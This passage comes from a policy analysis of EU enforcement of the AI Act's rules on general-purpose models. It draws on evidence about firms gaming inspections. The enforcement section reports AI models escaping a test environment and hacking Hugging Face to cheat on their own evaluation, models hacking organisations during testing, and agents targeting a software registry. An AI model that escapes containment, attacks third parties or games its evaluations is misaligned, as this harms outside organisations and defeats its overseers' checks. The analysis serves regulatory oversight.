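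The Code is vulnerable to the same problem because signatories write their own frameworks. If examiners mainly check whether a developer did what its framework says, the most ambitious framework is the easiest to breach. The AI Office could reduce this risk by judging every framework against a common minimum and not penalising developers who miss commitments beyond it. Gallagher would go further and have an outside body write the standards, as happens in accounting.

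SB 53 also comes close to setting a price for violations, as the fine for lateness did in Haifa. That fine was 0.18% of a month's pay for a parent on the average Israeli salary. The maximum fine under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, or 0.06% of a month's revenue for a company that makes $20 billion a year, roughly what Gallagher reports for Anthropic. The AI Act's maximum of 3% of annual turnover is 36% of a month's revenue. No company would treat a fine that large as a price for breaking the rules, provided the Commission is willing to impose it.

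### From people to companies

In a company, only the employees can feel guilt, and they disagree with each other. In the Haifa and Bavaria studies, the person who had the motive also made the decision and paid the money. At an AI developer, the engineers with the strongest convictions rarely set the release date. Questions from outside may insult them a little, but may also give them an argument to use against colleagues, as seems to happen with risk managers at closely supervised banks.

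Of the ways pressure could backfire, the loss of credit probably applies most to AI developers, because companies care a great deal about reputation, and resentment probably applies least. Unlike parents and church members, companies also have rivals that gain when a company behaves well. Conviction is hard to keep up alone. Short and Toffel found that plants kept their promises when regulators also watched their competitors, which closely fits Anthropic's complaint. A developer that wants to be careful may welcome heavy scrutiny as long as its competitors get it too.

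Examinations can also take time away from safety work. In the running example, answering one examination costs a fifth as much as a year's safety work, so if the same engineers do both, each examination displaces a fifth of that work. This has the same effect on the model as crowding out, though the cause is different, and it affects careful developers as much as careless ones.

Neither the threat nor the examination did much damage to the will to comply among people who were already complying for their own reasons. The damage in these studies came mostly from penalties too small to matter or promises extracted under pressure. Poor examinations are the exception, as with the ineffective audits in Kasper and Alm's experiment and the early postal audits of American taxpayers. The people audited may have lost respect for the auditors, or they may only have learned how little the auditors could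 detect.

Even if scrutiny destroyed a developer's conviction altogether, the developer would still do the safety work that examiners can check, as long as the Office examined signatories often enough. It would then be like the developer in the tax model, which complies only when it calculates that doing so is worthwhile. The worst policy is therefore one that bothers careful developers enough to weaken their conviction but examines them too rarely to make up for the loss.

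No examination rate would restore effort that examiners can't see, and researchers have not measured how much of this effort AI developers make.

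## Evidence on gaming the rules that select whom to inspect

To examine careful developers less often, a regulator has to identify them by signs it can see before the examination, such as a signature, a company's size or the number of incidents it reports. These signs stand in for safety work that the regulator can't see. A firm games the rule when it changes a sign without changing its conduct.

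Firms have a reason to game any rule they know about, because faking the signs of being careful is often cheaper than being careful. In the tax model, the developer saved 35 million euros a year by skipping its safety work when the AI Office examined it with a probability of only 0.1. If looking careful were enough to get that low probability of examination, the developer would pay up to 35 million euros a year for the appearance.

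In other fields, firms have gamed selection rules by adjusting their size, their timing, their data or their paperwork.

### Staying below a threshold

Spain's tax office has a special unit for firms that report more than 6 million euros of revenue a year. Tax rates and filing rules don't change at that threshold, but the unit has more auditors per firm than the rest of the office. Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez (2018), in *Under the Radar*, found that firms cluster just below the threshold. In the 2015 working paper, which uses data from 1995 to 2007, they estimated that firms cut their reported revenue by an average of 94,000 euros, or about 1.6%, including firms that did not adjust. For firms that did adjust, the researchers could only bound the average cut between 276,000 and 520,000 euros, or 4.6% and 8.7% of reported revenue.

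Much of this seems to have been misreporting. If the firms had really produced less, materials and wages would both have taken a smaller share of revenue just below the line than above it. Instead, wages took a smaller share and materials a larger one, which suggests that firms were hiding sales, overstating purchases and paying some staff off the books.

The crowding was strongest among firms that sell to other businesses. Their invoices also appear in their customers' accounts, so closer monitoring threatens them more than it threatens firms that sell to consumers, such as restaurants. Crowding below a threshold is therefore a rough measure of how much firms fear the scrutiny above it. If firms don't crowd below it, they may not think the extra scrutiny is worth avoiding.

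AI laws use similar thresholds. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations. California's SB 53 and the laws that take effect in New York and Illinois in January 2027 set the threshold at 10^26, according to a July 2026 summary by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Most of the duties in the three states also apply only to companies with more than $500 million of revenue in the previous year.

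The revenue line probably won't cause much gaming. If an AI company could lower its reported revenue by 8.7%, the upper bound on the average cut by the Spanish firms that adjusted, it could get below the line only if its true revenue were between $500 million and about $548 million, and few developers of such large models are in that range. Developers have more freedom with computing power, because they can limit the computation used in training and use more when the model answers questions, which also improves the answers. This is only a possibility, since no developer is publicly known to have held a model below either compute line to avoid the rules. The EU's AI Office can also bring in a model below the line or exempt one above it, a safeguard the Spanish tax office lacked.

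Signing only part of the Code is another way for a developer to choose how it is classified. xAI signed only one chapter, but it is the most demanding one, so its choice does not look like gaming. Developers could use partial signature to game the rules if the AI Office treated anyone on its list as a full signatory and asked them fewer questions about everything.

### Behaving well only when watched

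The American Clean Air Act requires counties to keep airborne fine dust below a national limit. Many official monitors measure it only one day in six, on dates that the EPA publishes a year ahead. In *Unwatched Pollution*, Zou (2021) used satellite measurements from 2001 to 2013 to compare those days with the others. Pollution near these monitors was 1.6% lower on monitored days, about the same as the gap between weekdays and weekends. There was no gap around sites that measure every day, and the gap disappeared where a monitor was retired.

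The gap varied widely around this average. It was over 7% when a county's recent readings had come close to the limit and almost zero when its air had been clean. If the larger gap also applied to the ground readings, the official record would understate true pollution by about 6% when accuracy mattered most.

Zou found that polluters cut back on monitored days and did not shift their pollution to other days. The air was therefore slightly cleaner than it would have been without monitoring, but the monitoring record made it look cleaner than it was. Local governments, which face the penalties, may have helped coordinate the cuts. Across 346 cities and metropolitan areas, they were 10% more likely to issue a public warning asking people to pollute less on monitored days.

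An AI developer could do the same by tightening its filters while examiners have access, much as Volkswagen's cars cut their emissions under test conditions. Even if the Commission makes it switch off logging, the developer still knows which access it gave the examiners. The Code's timetable is also fairly predictable. According to METR, a signatory should bring in outside evaluators for each new frontier model, and at least every six months after that for its most capable models. If a safeguard slows the product down, the developer could make it strict in those weeks and loosen it in between.

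No developer is known to have done this to a regulator. The AI Office could make it harder at little cost by running some of its tests through ordinary customer accounts at undisclosed times.

### Shaping self-reported data

In late 1981, American safety inspectors began using a plant's own injury records to decide whether to inspect it. In *The Effect of OSHA Records-Check Inspections on Reported Occupational Injuries*, Ruser and Smith (1988) compared states and industries that adopted this procedure with those that did not. Among 3,059 uninspected plants, reported injury rates fell by an estimated 5% to 14% where the procedure could apply.

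Some of that fall may have been real, since employers could also avoid inspection by having fewer accidents, and reported figures alone can't separate real improvement from misreporting. But other evidence suggests that employers' records are unreliable. In 2009 the GAO, Congress's audit office, surveyed health practitioners who treat injured workers. Over a third said employers or workers had pressured them to give too little treatment, so that the employer would not have to record the injury.

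OSHA audited the records of about 250 of some 130,000 worksites a year, so an average site could expect an audit about once in 520 years. Inspectors usually came about two years after the injuries, when many of the workers had left. They did not always interview workers, who were the only source of information that employers did not control.

Firms can also skew data without recording anything false. Rules for American drinking water once gave some utilities a reason to take more samples than the law required. Suppose, to simplify, that a utility breaks the rule if it finds bacteria in more than 5% of its samples. If two of its 30 samples are bad, its rate is 6.7% and it is over the limit. Ten more clean samples bring the rate down to 5%, though the water is the same. Bennear, Jessoe and Olmstead (2009), in *Sampling out*, studied monthly data from more than 500 Massachusetts systems between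 1993 and 2003. They found that the systems with the most to gain from extra samples were the most likely to take them, and that a significant number of additional violations would have been detected if every system had taken only the required number of samples.

Regulated parties can also game selection rules by measuring less. Mu, Rubin and Zou, in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, tested whether local agencies switch off air monitors on days when they forecast bad air. One monitor in Jersey City took 33% fewer samples on such days. Among more than 1,300 monitors nationwide, they found clusters that behaved similarly in 14 metropolitan areas.

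Developers have as much control over their data as these utilities and agencies did. A developer decides which prompts go into a safety test and how often to run it, so adding easy prompts would lower the failure rate, just as adding clean samples does. It also classifies its own incidents. The Code allows 15 days to report serious harm to health or property and two days to report serious disruption to critical infrastructure, but the developer first judges whether the harm was serious. The Commission has already questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. If reporting incidents leads to questions, developers have a reason to report less, although there is no evidence that either company has done so.

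The Code also makes some outside testing depend on the developer's opinion of its own model. METR notes that a signatory need not bring in an external evaluator for a new model that counts as "similarly safe or safer". Google relied on an earlier model's evaluations for a much stronger update. This was not necessarily gaming, but it shows that whether a model gets its own evaluations can depend on whether the developer calls it new.

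An audit tournament, which ranks developers by their disclosures, is open to the same manipulation unless the regulator has figures of its own.

### Documents without substance

Paperwork is the easiest sign of compliance to produce. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) models a company that sells an AI system to a business customer. The company chooses how open to be to auditors and how much to spend on reducing harm, and the regulator can fine it only if evidence turns up. The company meets only the minimum standard of openness, because more openness would cost money and make the company easier to catch. It then reduces harm only as far as the risk of a fine justifies. Burnat and Davidson call this proxy compliance.

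In their worked example, the system causes harm 60% of the time if the company does nothing, and the best outcome for society is no harm. If the customer cannot easily switch to another supplier and nobody audits independently, the company reduces the chance of harm to 37%. Easier switching lowers it to 27%, because the customer then has more reason to check. Adding strong independent audit rights brings it to zero. The paperwork is identical in all three cases. These figures come from numbers chosen to illustrate the model, so only their order is meaningful.

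The closest real case is the public summary of training data that Article 53 requires. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) describes the template as a "common minimal baseline". The duty began in August 2025. According to *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* by Open Future, a think tank that favours openness, OpenAI and Google published only very brief descriptions of their data in the documents accompanying the major models they released over the following months. Mistral included a section on its data in its technical documentation, but Open Future found that none of the three came near the detail in the template.

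Other developers followed the template. Tech Policy Press' *How Big AI Developers Are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* graded five early summaries, mostly from open-source developers, and only Microsoft's summary for its Phi model failed. Swiss AI, which makes the Apertus model, got top marks throughout. Open-source developers already publish much of their work, so a full summary adds little to their workload.

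Many more summaries appeared once the Commission could enforce the duty. On 7 August 2026, five days after its powers began, AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) counted 39 summaries and about 20 models without one. A later count in the lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* found 80 summaries and 46 models without one. Both totals rose, probably because the researchers found more models as well as more summaries. The researchers criticise many of the summaries as vague and incomplete.

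Thin summaries are the form of gaming with the best evidence in AI, though avoiding scrutiny is not the only possible motive. A thin summary also gives less help to copyright holders who might sue and keeps useful information from competitors. But the AI Office, which has been investigating the summaries, should expect thin ones if it mainly pursues developers that have published nothing. Identifying those developers is much quicker than reading the published summaries and judging which are empty.

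The same could happen to safety frameworks. The Code lists what a framework must contain, so a developer can write a few paragraphs under each heading and commit itself to little. The thin document that Anthropic published to satisfy California's law is a step in that direction. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether signatories' frameworks in Europe are like this, because the full text goes only to the AI Office and signatories must publish a summary only if that is necessary to deal with the risks.

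From 2028, Illinois will have independent auditors check each year whether a developer wrote, published and followed its framework, but not whether its models are safe. A developer that follows a weak framework would pass. If AI systems soon produce compliance documents cheaply, as O'Keefe and Frazier expect, a polished document will be even weaker evidence that a developer is careful.

### Keeping the criteria secret

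The US Internal Revenue Service scores tax returns by how likely an audit is to find unpaid tax, and it keeps the formula secret. A taxpayer who doesn't know which entries raise the score cannot adjust them to lower it.

A regulator that also wants its rule to work as an incentive cannot keep the rule fully secret, because developers cannot try to earn lighter scrutiny by meeting a criterion they don't know. Full secrecy would remove the rule effect, which is the reason for varying scrutiny by conduct. The Bavarian church's letters show the trade-off, because announcing the 10-euro threshold raised payments, but mostly to just above it.

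The AI Office would also struggle to keep a selection formula secret. A tax office handles millions of returns, so nobody can work out its formula from a neighbour's audit. There are only 21 full signatories, and a few law firms that advise several of them could soon compare who received questions and why. A request under Article 91 must state its purpose, which reveals some of the reasoning, and a developer that suspected unequal treatment could ask a court to review the rest.

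The Office could announce what earns lighter scrutiny, such as passing a rerun of the developer's own evaluations, but keep secret which evaluations it will rerun and which oddities in a report make it suspicious. Developers would then know what to aim for but not what they could safely neglect.

### Random examinations, and when to announce them

Choosing some examinations at random limits what gaming can achieve, because every developer still has some chance of being examined. But random selection deters by itself only if it covers a large share of developers. If the Office drew two of the 21 signatories at random each year, a developer that perfectly gamed the other selection rules would face an expected fine of about 14 million euros for skipping safety work that costs 50 million. The Office would have to draw seven a year to deter that developer.

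Two random examinations a year would still help measure how much gaming there is. Suppose half of the signatories were skipping the work, and an examination found an existing breach half the time. Ten random examinations over five years would then have only about a 6% chance of finding nothing. If one signatory in ten were in breach, that chance would be about 60%. A clean result would therefore be strong evidence against widespread gaming, but it could easily miss a single bad developer. The Office also could not use those examinations on developers it already suspected, and in Gujarat, inspections of plants that officials chose did much more good than random inspections.

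Random inspections work because firms can't predict them, but sometimes a regulator does better by announcing what it will inspect. *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* (Lazear, 2006) compares school examinations with speed traps. When learning takes students a lot of effort and the examiner can test only a little of the material, a surprise test gives them so little incentive to study any one part that they learn nothing. Announcing exactly what will be on the test gets them to learn at least that material.

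The same reasoning applies to a single AI developer. Suppose its 50 million euros of safety work consists of ten equally expensive parts, and the Office examines the developer every year but can check only some of them. Skipping a part saves the developer 5 million, but if the Office checks that part, the developer pays 15 million in fines on average. It therefore does a part only if the chance of a check is above one in three.

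| Parts the Office can check | Parts the developer does if the Office announces nothing | If it announces exactly which parts | If it announces a shortlist and draws from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 8 |
| 4 | 10 | 4 | 10 |

With fewer than four checks, silence about which parts will be checked achieves nothing, because the chance of a check is too low to induce work on any part. With four or more, silence induces all the work, and naming the parts to be checked would lose most of it. The shortlist does at least as well as the other methods in every row. With four checks, the shortlist is all ten parts, so a regulator that can make enough checks has no reason to narrow it.

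Eeckhout, Persico and Todd (2010), in *A Theory of Optimal Random Crackdowns*, reach a similar result for choosing people. Suppose half of 100 citizens would commit a crime unless they were certain to be caught, and police can check 50 people. If the police check at random, 50 people offend. If they announce that they will check everyone with brown eyes, and half the population has brown eyes, only the 25 would-be offenders with blue eyes offend. This works even though eye colour has nothing to do with crime, but it depends on people being unable to change their eye colour.

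That condition held fairly well in the Belgian province of East Flanders, where police publicised the place and approximate time of some of their speed checks. Eeckhout and colleagues studied all radar checks there from 2000 to 2003, which covered 6.5 million cars and led to 206,146 tickets. The announced checks rotated among roads almost mechanically, so drivers on an announced stretch were not especially prone to speeding. The researchers estimated that the value of the lives saved by slightly more enforcement was close to its cost.

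The condition holds less well for AI. If the Office announced that it would test for cyberattack risks this year, a developer could move engineers to that work from its safeguards against biological weapons. Announcing which companies it will examine avoids this, since a developer can't change whether it was selected, but it leaves the other companies unexamined for a year, which may be tolerable for speeding but not for dangerous AI capabilities.

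Experiments also favour disclosing less about who will be inspected than the arithmetic suggests. People facing random audits in the Brno experiment declared far more than was profitable. Regulators get some of that extra compliance without more inspections, and they lose it when they tell people they won't be checked. That probably explains why overall compliance fell when Alm and McKee announced who would be audited.

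*Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews* (Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz, 2020) shows that random visits suit a regulator that mainly wants to keep a firm working hard, while reviews at fixed dates suit one that mainly wants to stay informed. The Code's regular reports fit the second purpose, so the Office would have to run its own tests at unpredictable times to serve the first.

### Outside verification

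The remaining remedy is to get the information from a source other than the firm. Satellite data showed the gap in pollution between monitored and unmonitored days because counties had no control over the satellites. Measuring every day would have removed the opportunity to pollute more on unmonitored days. By Zou's figures, a monitor costs about $21,000 a year if it runs one day in six and $41,000 if it runs daily. For roughly 600 sites, the difference is about $12 million a year, a quarter of what the whole network costs.

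For AI, the counterparts would be a cloud provider's records of how much computing power a training run used, or tests by a laboratory that reports directly to the AI Office. Both would reveal commercial secrets to more people, and few laboratories can do the tests.

Local officials can also win over outside inspectors. China assigned outside firms to run cities' air-quality monitors, but did not assign any firm to its home city. *Strategic Capture of Monitors* found that cities still signed contracts with the firms that ran their monitors, and that measured pollution dropped around the time of signing. The arrangement did not increase such contracts among officials aged 58 or over, who no longer had a chance of promotion, which suggests that younger officials were protecting their careers.

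Illinois forbids auditors to have a financial interest in the developer or to be paid based on what they find. But the developer still hires the auditor and can hire a different one the next year. Under the Code, signatories also engage their own external evaluators. The experts the Commission can appoint to evaluate a model don't depend on the developer for their next contract, so they are the better check on a borderline developer.

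A company's own staff are often the cheapest alternative to its official reports, and the AI Office has an online tool for hearing from them, but the legal protection for people who use it varies. Employees whose contracts fall under EU law have enforceable protection against retaliation. California protects staff responsible for risk when they report a catastrophic danger to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or colleagues who can act on it, but its law does not list the AI Office. An engineer in San Francisco who reported to the AI Office would probably have to rely mainly on the promise not to retaliate that signatories make in the Code's safety chapter.

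## The first enforcement of the EU rules on general-purpose AI models

The AI Office has had the power to examine developers only since 2 August 2026, so its record covers four months. Public evidence suggests that officials pursued missing documents and serious incidents whether or not a company had signed the Code. But the Commission has named few of the companies it questioned, and much of what outsiders know comes from remarks by Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology.

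### Who signed and who refused

The Code had 26 signatories at the start, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). The list has since shrunk to 21 full signatories, plus xAI, which signed only the safety chapter. Every company that Euronews named as a signatory is still listed, but Accexible, a start-up on an earlier version of the European Commission's list, is not. Some early signatories may never have made a model that the rules cover.

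Meta refused to sign the Code in July 2025. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, wrote that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the AI Act. He also expected the EU's approach to hold back the development and release of advanced models in Europe. xAI made similar complaints about the parts it did not sign, especially the copyright chapter. The main Chinese developers did not sign either, and *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a wiki article, lists Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek among them.

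Google and Amazon signed, but CCIA Europe, a lobby that represents them as well as Meta, agreed with Meta. Agence Europe quotes its complaint that signatories are "at a disadvantage compared to non-signatories". When the first list of signatories came out, Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. He also reported nearly the opposite complaint from the US administration, which accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign.

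The pressure to sign the Code does not seem that strong. It should have worked best around 2 August 2026, when the Commission could first fine developers, but Meta, Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek are still not among the signatories. Maine's safety inspectors recruited almost every employer on their list by threatening rigorous inspections, whereas the Commission has only said that developers outside the Code "may" get more questions. The large developers that refused to sign evidently decided that they could accept that.

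### Four months of questions

Two incidents became public just before the Commission's powers began. OpenAI disclosed in July that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reports that the models reached the internet through a previously unknown software flaw to cheat on their own evaluation. On 31 July, Anthropic said that its models had hacked three organisations during testing.

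The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers before the Office, notes that they were titled "Simple request for information" but were more complicated than the title suggests. Developers of models with systemic risk had to answer additional questions about their duties under Article 55. Virkkunen described the requests two days later in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The table shows what is publicly known about whom the Commission questioned in 2026 and why.

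| When | Who received questions | Subject | Reason for choosing them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late August | Some developers of the most advanced models | Protecting models from theft, access for outside evaluators, monitoring of use after release | The Commission was already in close dialogue with the others |
| Late August | More than 30 AI companies | Copyright | They had not published a training-data summary or had not answered informal questions |
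| October | OpenAI and Anthropic | The summer's break-ins, and how the companies contain and test their models | The documents they had volunteered were insufficient |
| November | OpenAI and Anthropic | How many incidents there were, effects in the EU, changes to safety practice, reports that new models are harder to monitor | The Commission wanted more detail |

The October row comes from Constantin (2026), *'AI must remain under human direction'*, which summarises a Euronews report. The November row comes from Uuk.

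In early December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open in December or January (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). A spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies. The Commission has not announced any fines, findings of breach or model evaluations under these rules.

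The Commission had already hardened its tone on 11 September, when its spokesperson Thomas Regnier told the developers to "get their house in order" and mentioned that it could recall a model. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had never before publicly raised a recall in connection with particular incidents.

Both companies could argue that the AI Act does not cover the summer's incidents, because it exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Lawyers told Euronews that this exemption applies. The Commission could point to Article 55, which requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks that stem from a model's "development" as well as from its sale or use. People who spoke to Bloomberg thought the break-ins could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. OpenAI's defence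 may also be weaker because one of its two models was its flagship, Sol, and the exemption is harder to claim for a model that is already on sale.

If the exemption holds, the fine in the tax model is zero for the conduct that attracted the most scrutiny, and examinations would deter it only through their cost and the publicity. Signing the Code makes little difference. Signatories promise in its safety chapter to manage risk over a model's whole life, including development, but the Code creates no legal obligations, so the Commission cannot fine them simply for breaking that promise.

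### Did scrutiny follow signatures?

The copyright requests don't show that the Office singled out companies that had not signed the Code. More than 30 companies received them and only 21 have signed the copyright chapter, so at least ten recipients had not. But most developers have not signed. If the rules cover 70 developers, for example, and 49 of them are outside the Code, then 31 requests sent at random would reach about 22 outsiders on average, well above the known minimum of ten.

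Even if nearly all recipients were non-signatories, that would not show that signing the Code itself made a request less likely. Virkkunen says the Commission wrote to developers that had left a gap, and signatories are probably less likely to have left one. To separate the two explanations, someone would have to look only at developers without a training-data summary and compare how often signatories and non-signatories received a request. Only the Commission can make this comparison, and it could do so quickly.

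OpenAI and Anthropic are better evidence, because both signed the whole Code and have still faced at least two rounds of formal questions. Signing therefore does not exempt a developer from scrutiny, though it might reduce it. Any regulator would question a company whose models had broken into other organisations, so the incidents could have outweighed any leniency the two had earned by signing. A fair test would need a developer that had not signed the Code and had a similar incident, and no such case is public.

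Virkkunen attributed the choice of developers for the August safety requests to cooperation, saying that the Commission had skipped those it was already talking with. This fits the informational reading of the Commission's policy, in which extra questions fill gaps in what the Office knows. Article 91 of the AI Act also allows the Office to hold a structured dialogue with a developer before sending it a request.

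Cooperation and signature overlap, which weakens the test. Signatories had a year of help from the Office in carrying out the Code, and they can sit on its taskforce. If they made up most of the developers in close dialogue, a rule based on dialogue would spare much the same companies as a rule based on signature. Informal dialogue also carries less legal risk for a company, because the Act's fine for misleading information applies to answers to formal requests.

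OpenAI and Anthropic had handed over documents voluntarily, and Regnier said in September that the Commission was in close contact with both. They still received formal requests in October, after the Office judged the documents inadequate. Their cooperation seems to have earned them an informal first round, which took most of the time between the July incidents and the formal requests.

A developer's capability probably mattered as well. According to Constantin, Virkkunen told the AI Act's Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts, that the first requests had gone to developers of the most advanced models around the world. This resembles choosing workplaces by their predicted injuries, as in the American study of inspections.

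Missing documents explain one set of August requests, capability and a lack of dialogue explain the other, and incidents explain those in the autumn. None of these explanations depends on whether a developer had signed. That is some evidence against the view that the Office rewards signing for its own sake, though in this period the Office had more urgent reasons for choosing whom to examine. A preference for signatories would be easier to see in a quiet year, when officials have no incidents to investigate and must decide whom to examine next.

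### What happened to the incidents nobody reported

The autumn's events also bear on whether scrutiny makes developers more candid. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face break-in to the AI Office but, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, did not report two other episodes. In one, its agents turned a German-language website into an improvised forum. In the other, in May, they targeted RubyGems, an online software registry. Independent researchers disclosed the RubyGems episode in September and alleged that the agents had tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI said that it could not confirm the allegation and that the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to collect public information.

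OpenAI may have been within its rights. The Act requires developers to report "serious incidents" without undue delay but is unclear about how serious an incident must be. The Code is a little more definite, giving signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model, but the developer still decides what is serious. Euractiv infers that OpenAI reads the duty narrowly.

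The incident that OpenAI reported led to formal questions and perhaps to an investigation, while a company that reported nothing in May was not contacted until outsiders spoke up. From those facts alone, a developer would learn to report less. The November request partly corrects this, because once the Commission has formally asked how many incidents there were, omitting one is an offence, however the developer interprets "serious". The Office could ask every developer of an advanced model the same question each year, signatory or not, with very little effort.

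In mid-September, OpenAI published further cases in which its models had acted unexpectedly and announced an internal process for reporting such cases faster. This came days after the RubyGems disclosure and a Commission warning to take incident reporting seriously, and in the same week that the heads of several leading developers agreed to do more about safety. Any of these could have prompted the changes. The threat of enforcement may also have affected what OpenAI published earlier. *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026) reported that the company explained how its work aligned with the Code two days before the Commission's powers began. Publishing such an explanation takes little effort, though, and need not involve any extra safety work.

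### What the secrecy of requests conceals

The AI Act obliges the Commission to keep the information it obtains confidential, which protects trade secrets and details that would help attackers. In practice the Commission also does not disclose who received a request, and Virkkunen named no recipients in August. When Euractiv asked Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral whether the Commission had contacted them, none replied immediately.

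Outsiders therefore don't know whether Meta has received a request, how many developers of advanced models have, how many questions each had to answer, or how long the answers took to write. The number of questions and the time spent answering them matter because a regulator could send signatories requests but ask less of them. If the Office sent two developers one "simple request" each, one with five questions and the other with fifty, a count of requests would make their treatment look equal.

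The information that leaks out is also unrepresentative. Journalists hear about OpenAI and Anthropic because those companies' incidents made headlines worldwide, while a request to a small French or Chinese developer would probably never reach the press. Most of the famous American developers signed the Code, so press reports are likely to overstate the share of scrutiny that falls on signatories.

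The Commission could publish figures without names, such as the number of signatories and non-signatories that received requests and the average number of questions in each group. This would be harmless for the copyright requests, but it could reveal which developers of the most advanced models received requests. So few of these developers have not signed the Code that a figure of four out of four would identify them all. Publishing the figures a year late would reduce the harm.

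### Comparing what signatories and others publish

Another way to judge the Code is by whether its signatories behave better. The most widely quoted comparison is the AI Safety Index, in which independent experts grade companies mainly on what they have made public. Its publisher, the Future of Life Institute, campaigns for stricter AI rules. The table shows results from the first three editions for six companies that appear in all of them.

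| Company | Position on the Code | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Signed | C | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | Signed | D+ | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | Signed | D+ | C- | C |
| xAI | Signed safety chapter only | D- | D | D |
| Meta | Refused | F | D | D |
| Zhipu AI | Not signed | D | F | D |

In December 2025, full signatories did better on the index than everyone else, but they had also done better a year earlier, seven months before the Code existed. Most of their improvement came by July 2025, before the Commission had published a list of signatories. Between July and December, OpenAI and Google each rose by one step, Zhipu rose by two, and the other three stayed where they were. The index therefore provides no evidence that signing made a difference in those first months, but it could not have detected a small effect, because it covers few companies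 and its criteria changed between editions.

xAI is an interesting case, since it signed the chapter that matters most for safety and still got the same grade as Meta. Meta had published a framework for managing the risks of its advanced models in February 2025, five months before it refused to sign.

On openness the two groups overlap even more. In the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, by researchers at Stanford and other universities, IBM scored 95 out of 100 and Mistral 18, though both are signatories. Meta, which did not sign, scored 31. The early training-data summaries show a similar overlap. Among those that Tech Policy Press graded, the only failure came from a signatory, Microsoft, while Swiss AI, which is not a signatory, got top marks. The Midas Project recorded strained safety promises at four companies, all of which had signed the safety chapter. But it watches the best-known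 American developers most closely, so its record can't be used to rank signatories below the rest.

Even if a future index showed signatories pulling ahead, it would be hard to credit the Code, because the companies that signed were already publishing more and had larger safety and policy teams. Article 55 binds both signatories and non-signatories, so fear of a fine could improve both groups. An index based on public documents also mostly measures what companies write about their safety work. The Frameworks and Model Reports that the Code requires go to the AI Office, so a signatory could improve its safety work a good deal without changing its public grade, or publish more without improving that work.

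Testing whether signing the Code changes a company's conduct is difficult but possible, even though no regulator could assign signatures at random. If a company signs late, for example, researchers could compare its conduct before and after signing with that of similar companies over the same period. So far no large developer has signed late, and this kind of study would need evaluation records that only the AI Office can demand.

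### Forty people and the developers' own word

The unit that would have to read those records is small. In June 2026, Virkkunen told the European Parliament that the AI Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, most with technical backgrounds (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). Stan put the unit at 36 in late July. According to a New York Times report summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026), the unit had about 40 staff by late September, and limits on staff and budget had hampered enforcement.

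*EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, gives a more hopeful account, in which the AI Office expands by 38 people who would begin monitoring companies. If all 38 were new, the number of people doing this work would roughly double. But the existing unit is so close to that size that the report may be describing the same people.

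In Maine, a full safety inspection of a large employer took six to nine inspectors at least three months. If a thorough examination of an AI developer took as much staff time, the unit's 40 people could do between 18 and 27 a year, provided they did nothing else. The hypothetical developer in the earlier sections complied only if the Office examined about seven of the 21 signatories each year, which at that rate would take between a quarter and two fifths of the unit's time.

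That seems feasible, but in the rest of their time the staff must read every signatory's Framework and Model Reports, work out what non-signatories are doing from documents in whatever form those companies choose, and respond to incidents. In early December the unit was still assessing OpenAI and Anthropic's replies to the October questions. If two companies can occupy the unit for two months, the first thing it drops will be the quiet examinations of companies that have done nothing newsworthy. Uuk notes that Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament from the same party as the Commission's president, has said that enforcement is "not on the level" he would like.

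The Office does have outside help from the EU's cybersecurity agency, which supports the European Commission, and from the Scientific Panel, whose 60 experts can warn it about systemic risks. The Commission called a special meeting of the panel on 9 October about models escaping control. But the panel's members serve in a personal capacity alongside their ordinary jobs, so they are better suited to advising on a hard case than to carrying out seven examinations a year.

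In November, several civil society groups, joined by the researcher Stuart Russell and two members of the European Parliament, wrote an open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk describes. They pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and urged the EU to build the capacity to verify those claims, such as how much computing power a developer used and what its evaluations found.

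The Commission already has most of the legal power it would need for this. Article 92 lets it evaluate a model to judge compliance when the answers it has received are insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks. The letter is mainly about staff and equipment. Its argument applies particularly to lighter scrutiny for signatories, because without the capacity to verify, the Office would accept signatories' documents unchecked and ask non-signatories for more documents of the same kind.

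### How far EU law allows different treatment

EU law limits how the Commission uses its powers, so it could not simply choose to burden developers that refuse to sign. No court has yet applied those limits to the AI Act's rules on general-purpose AI models.

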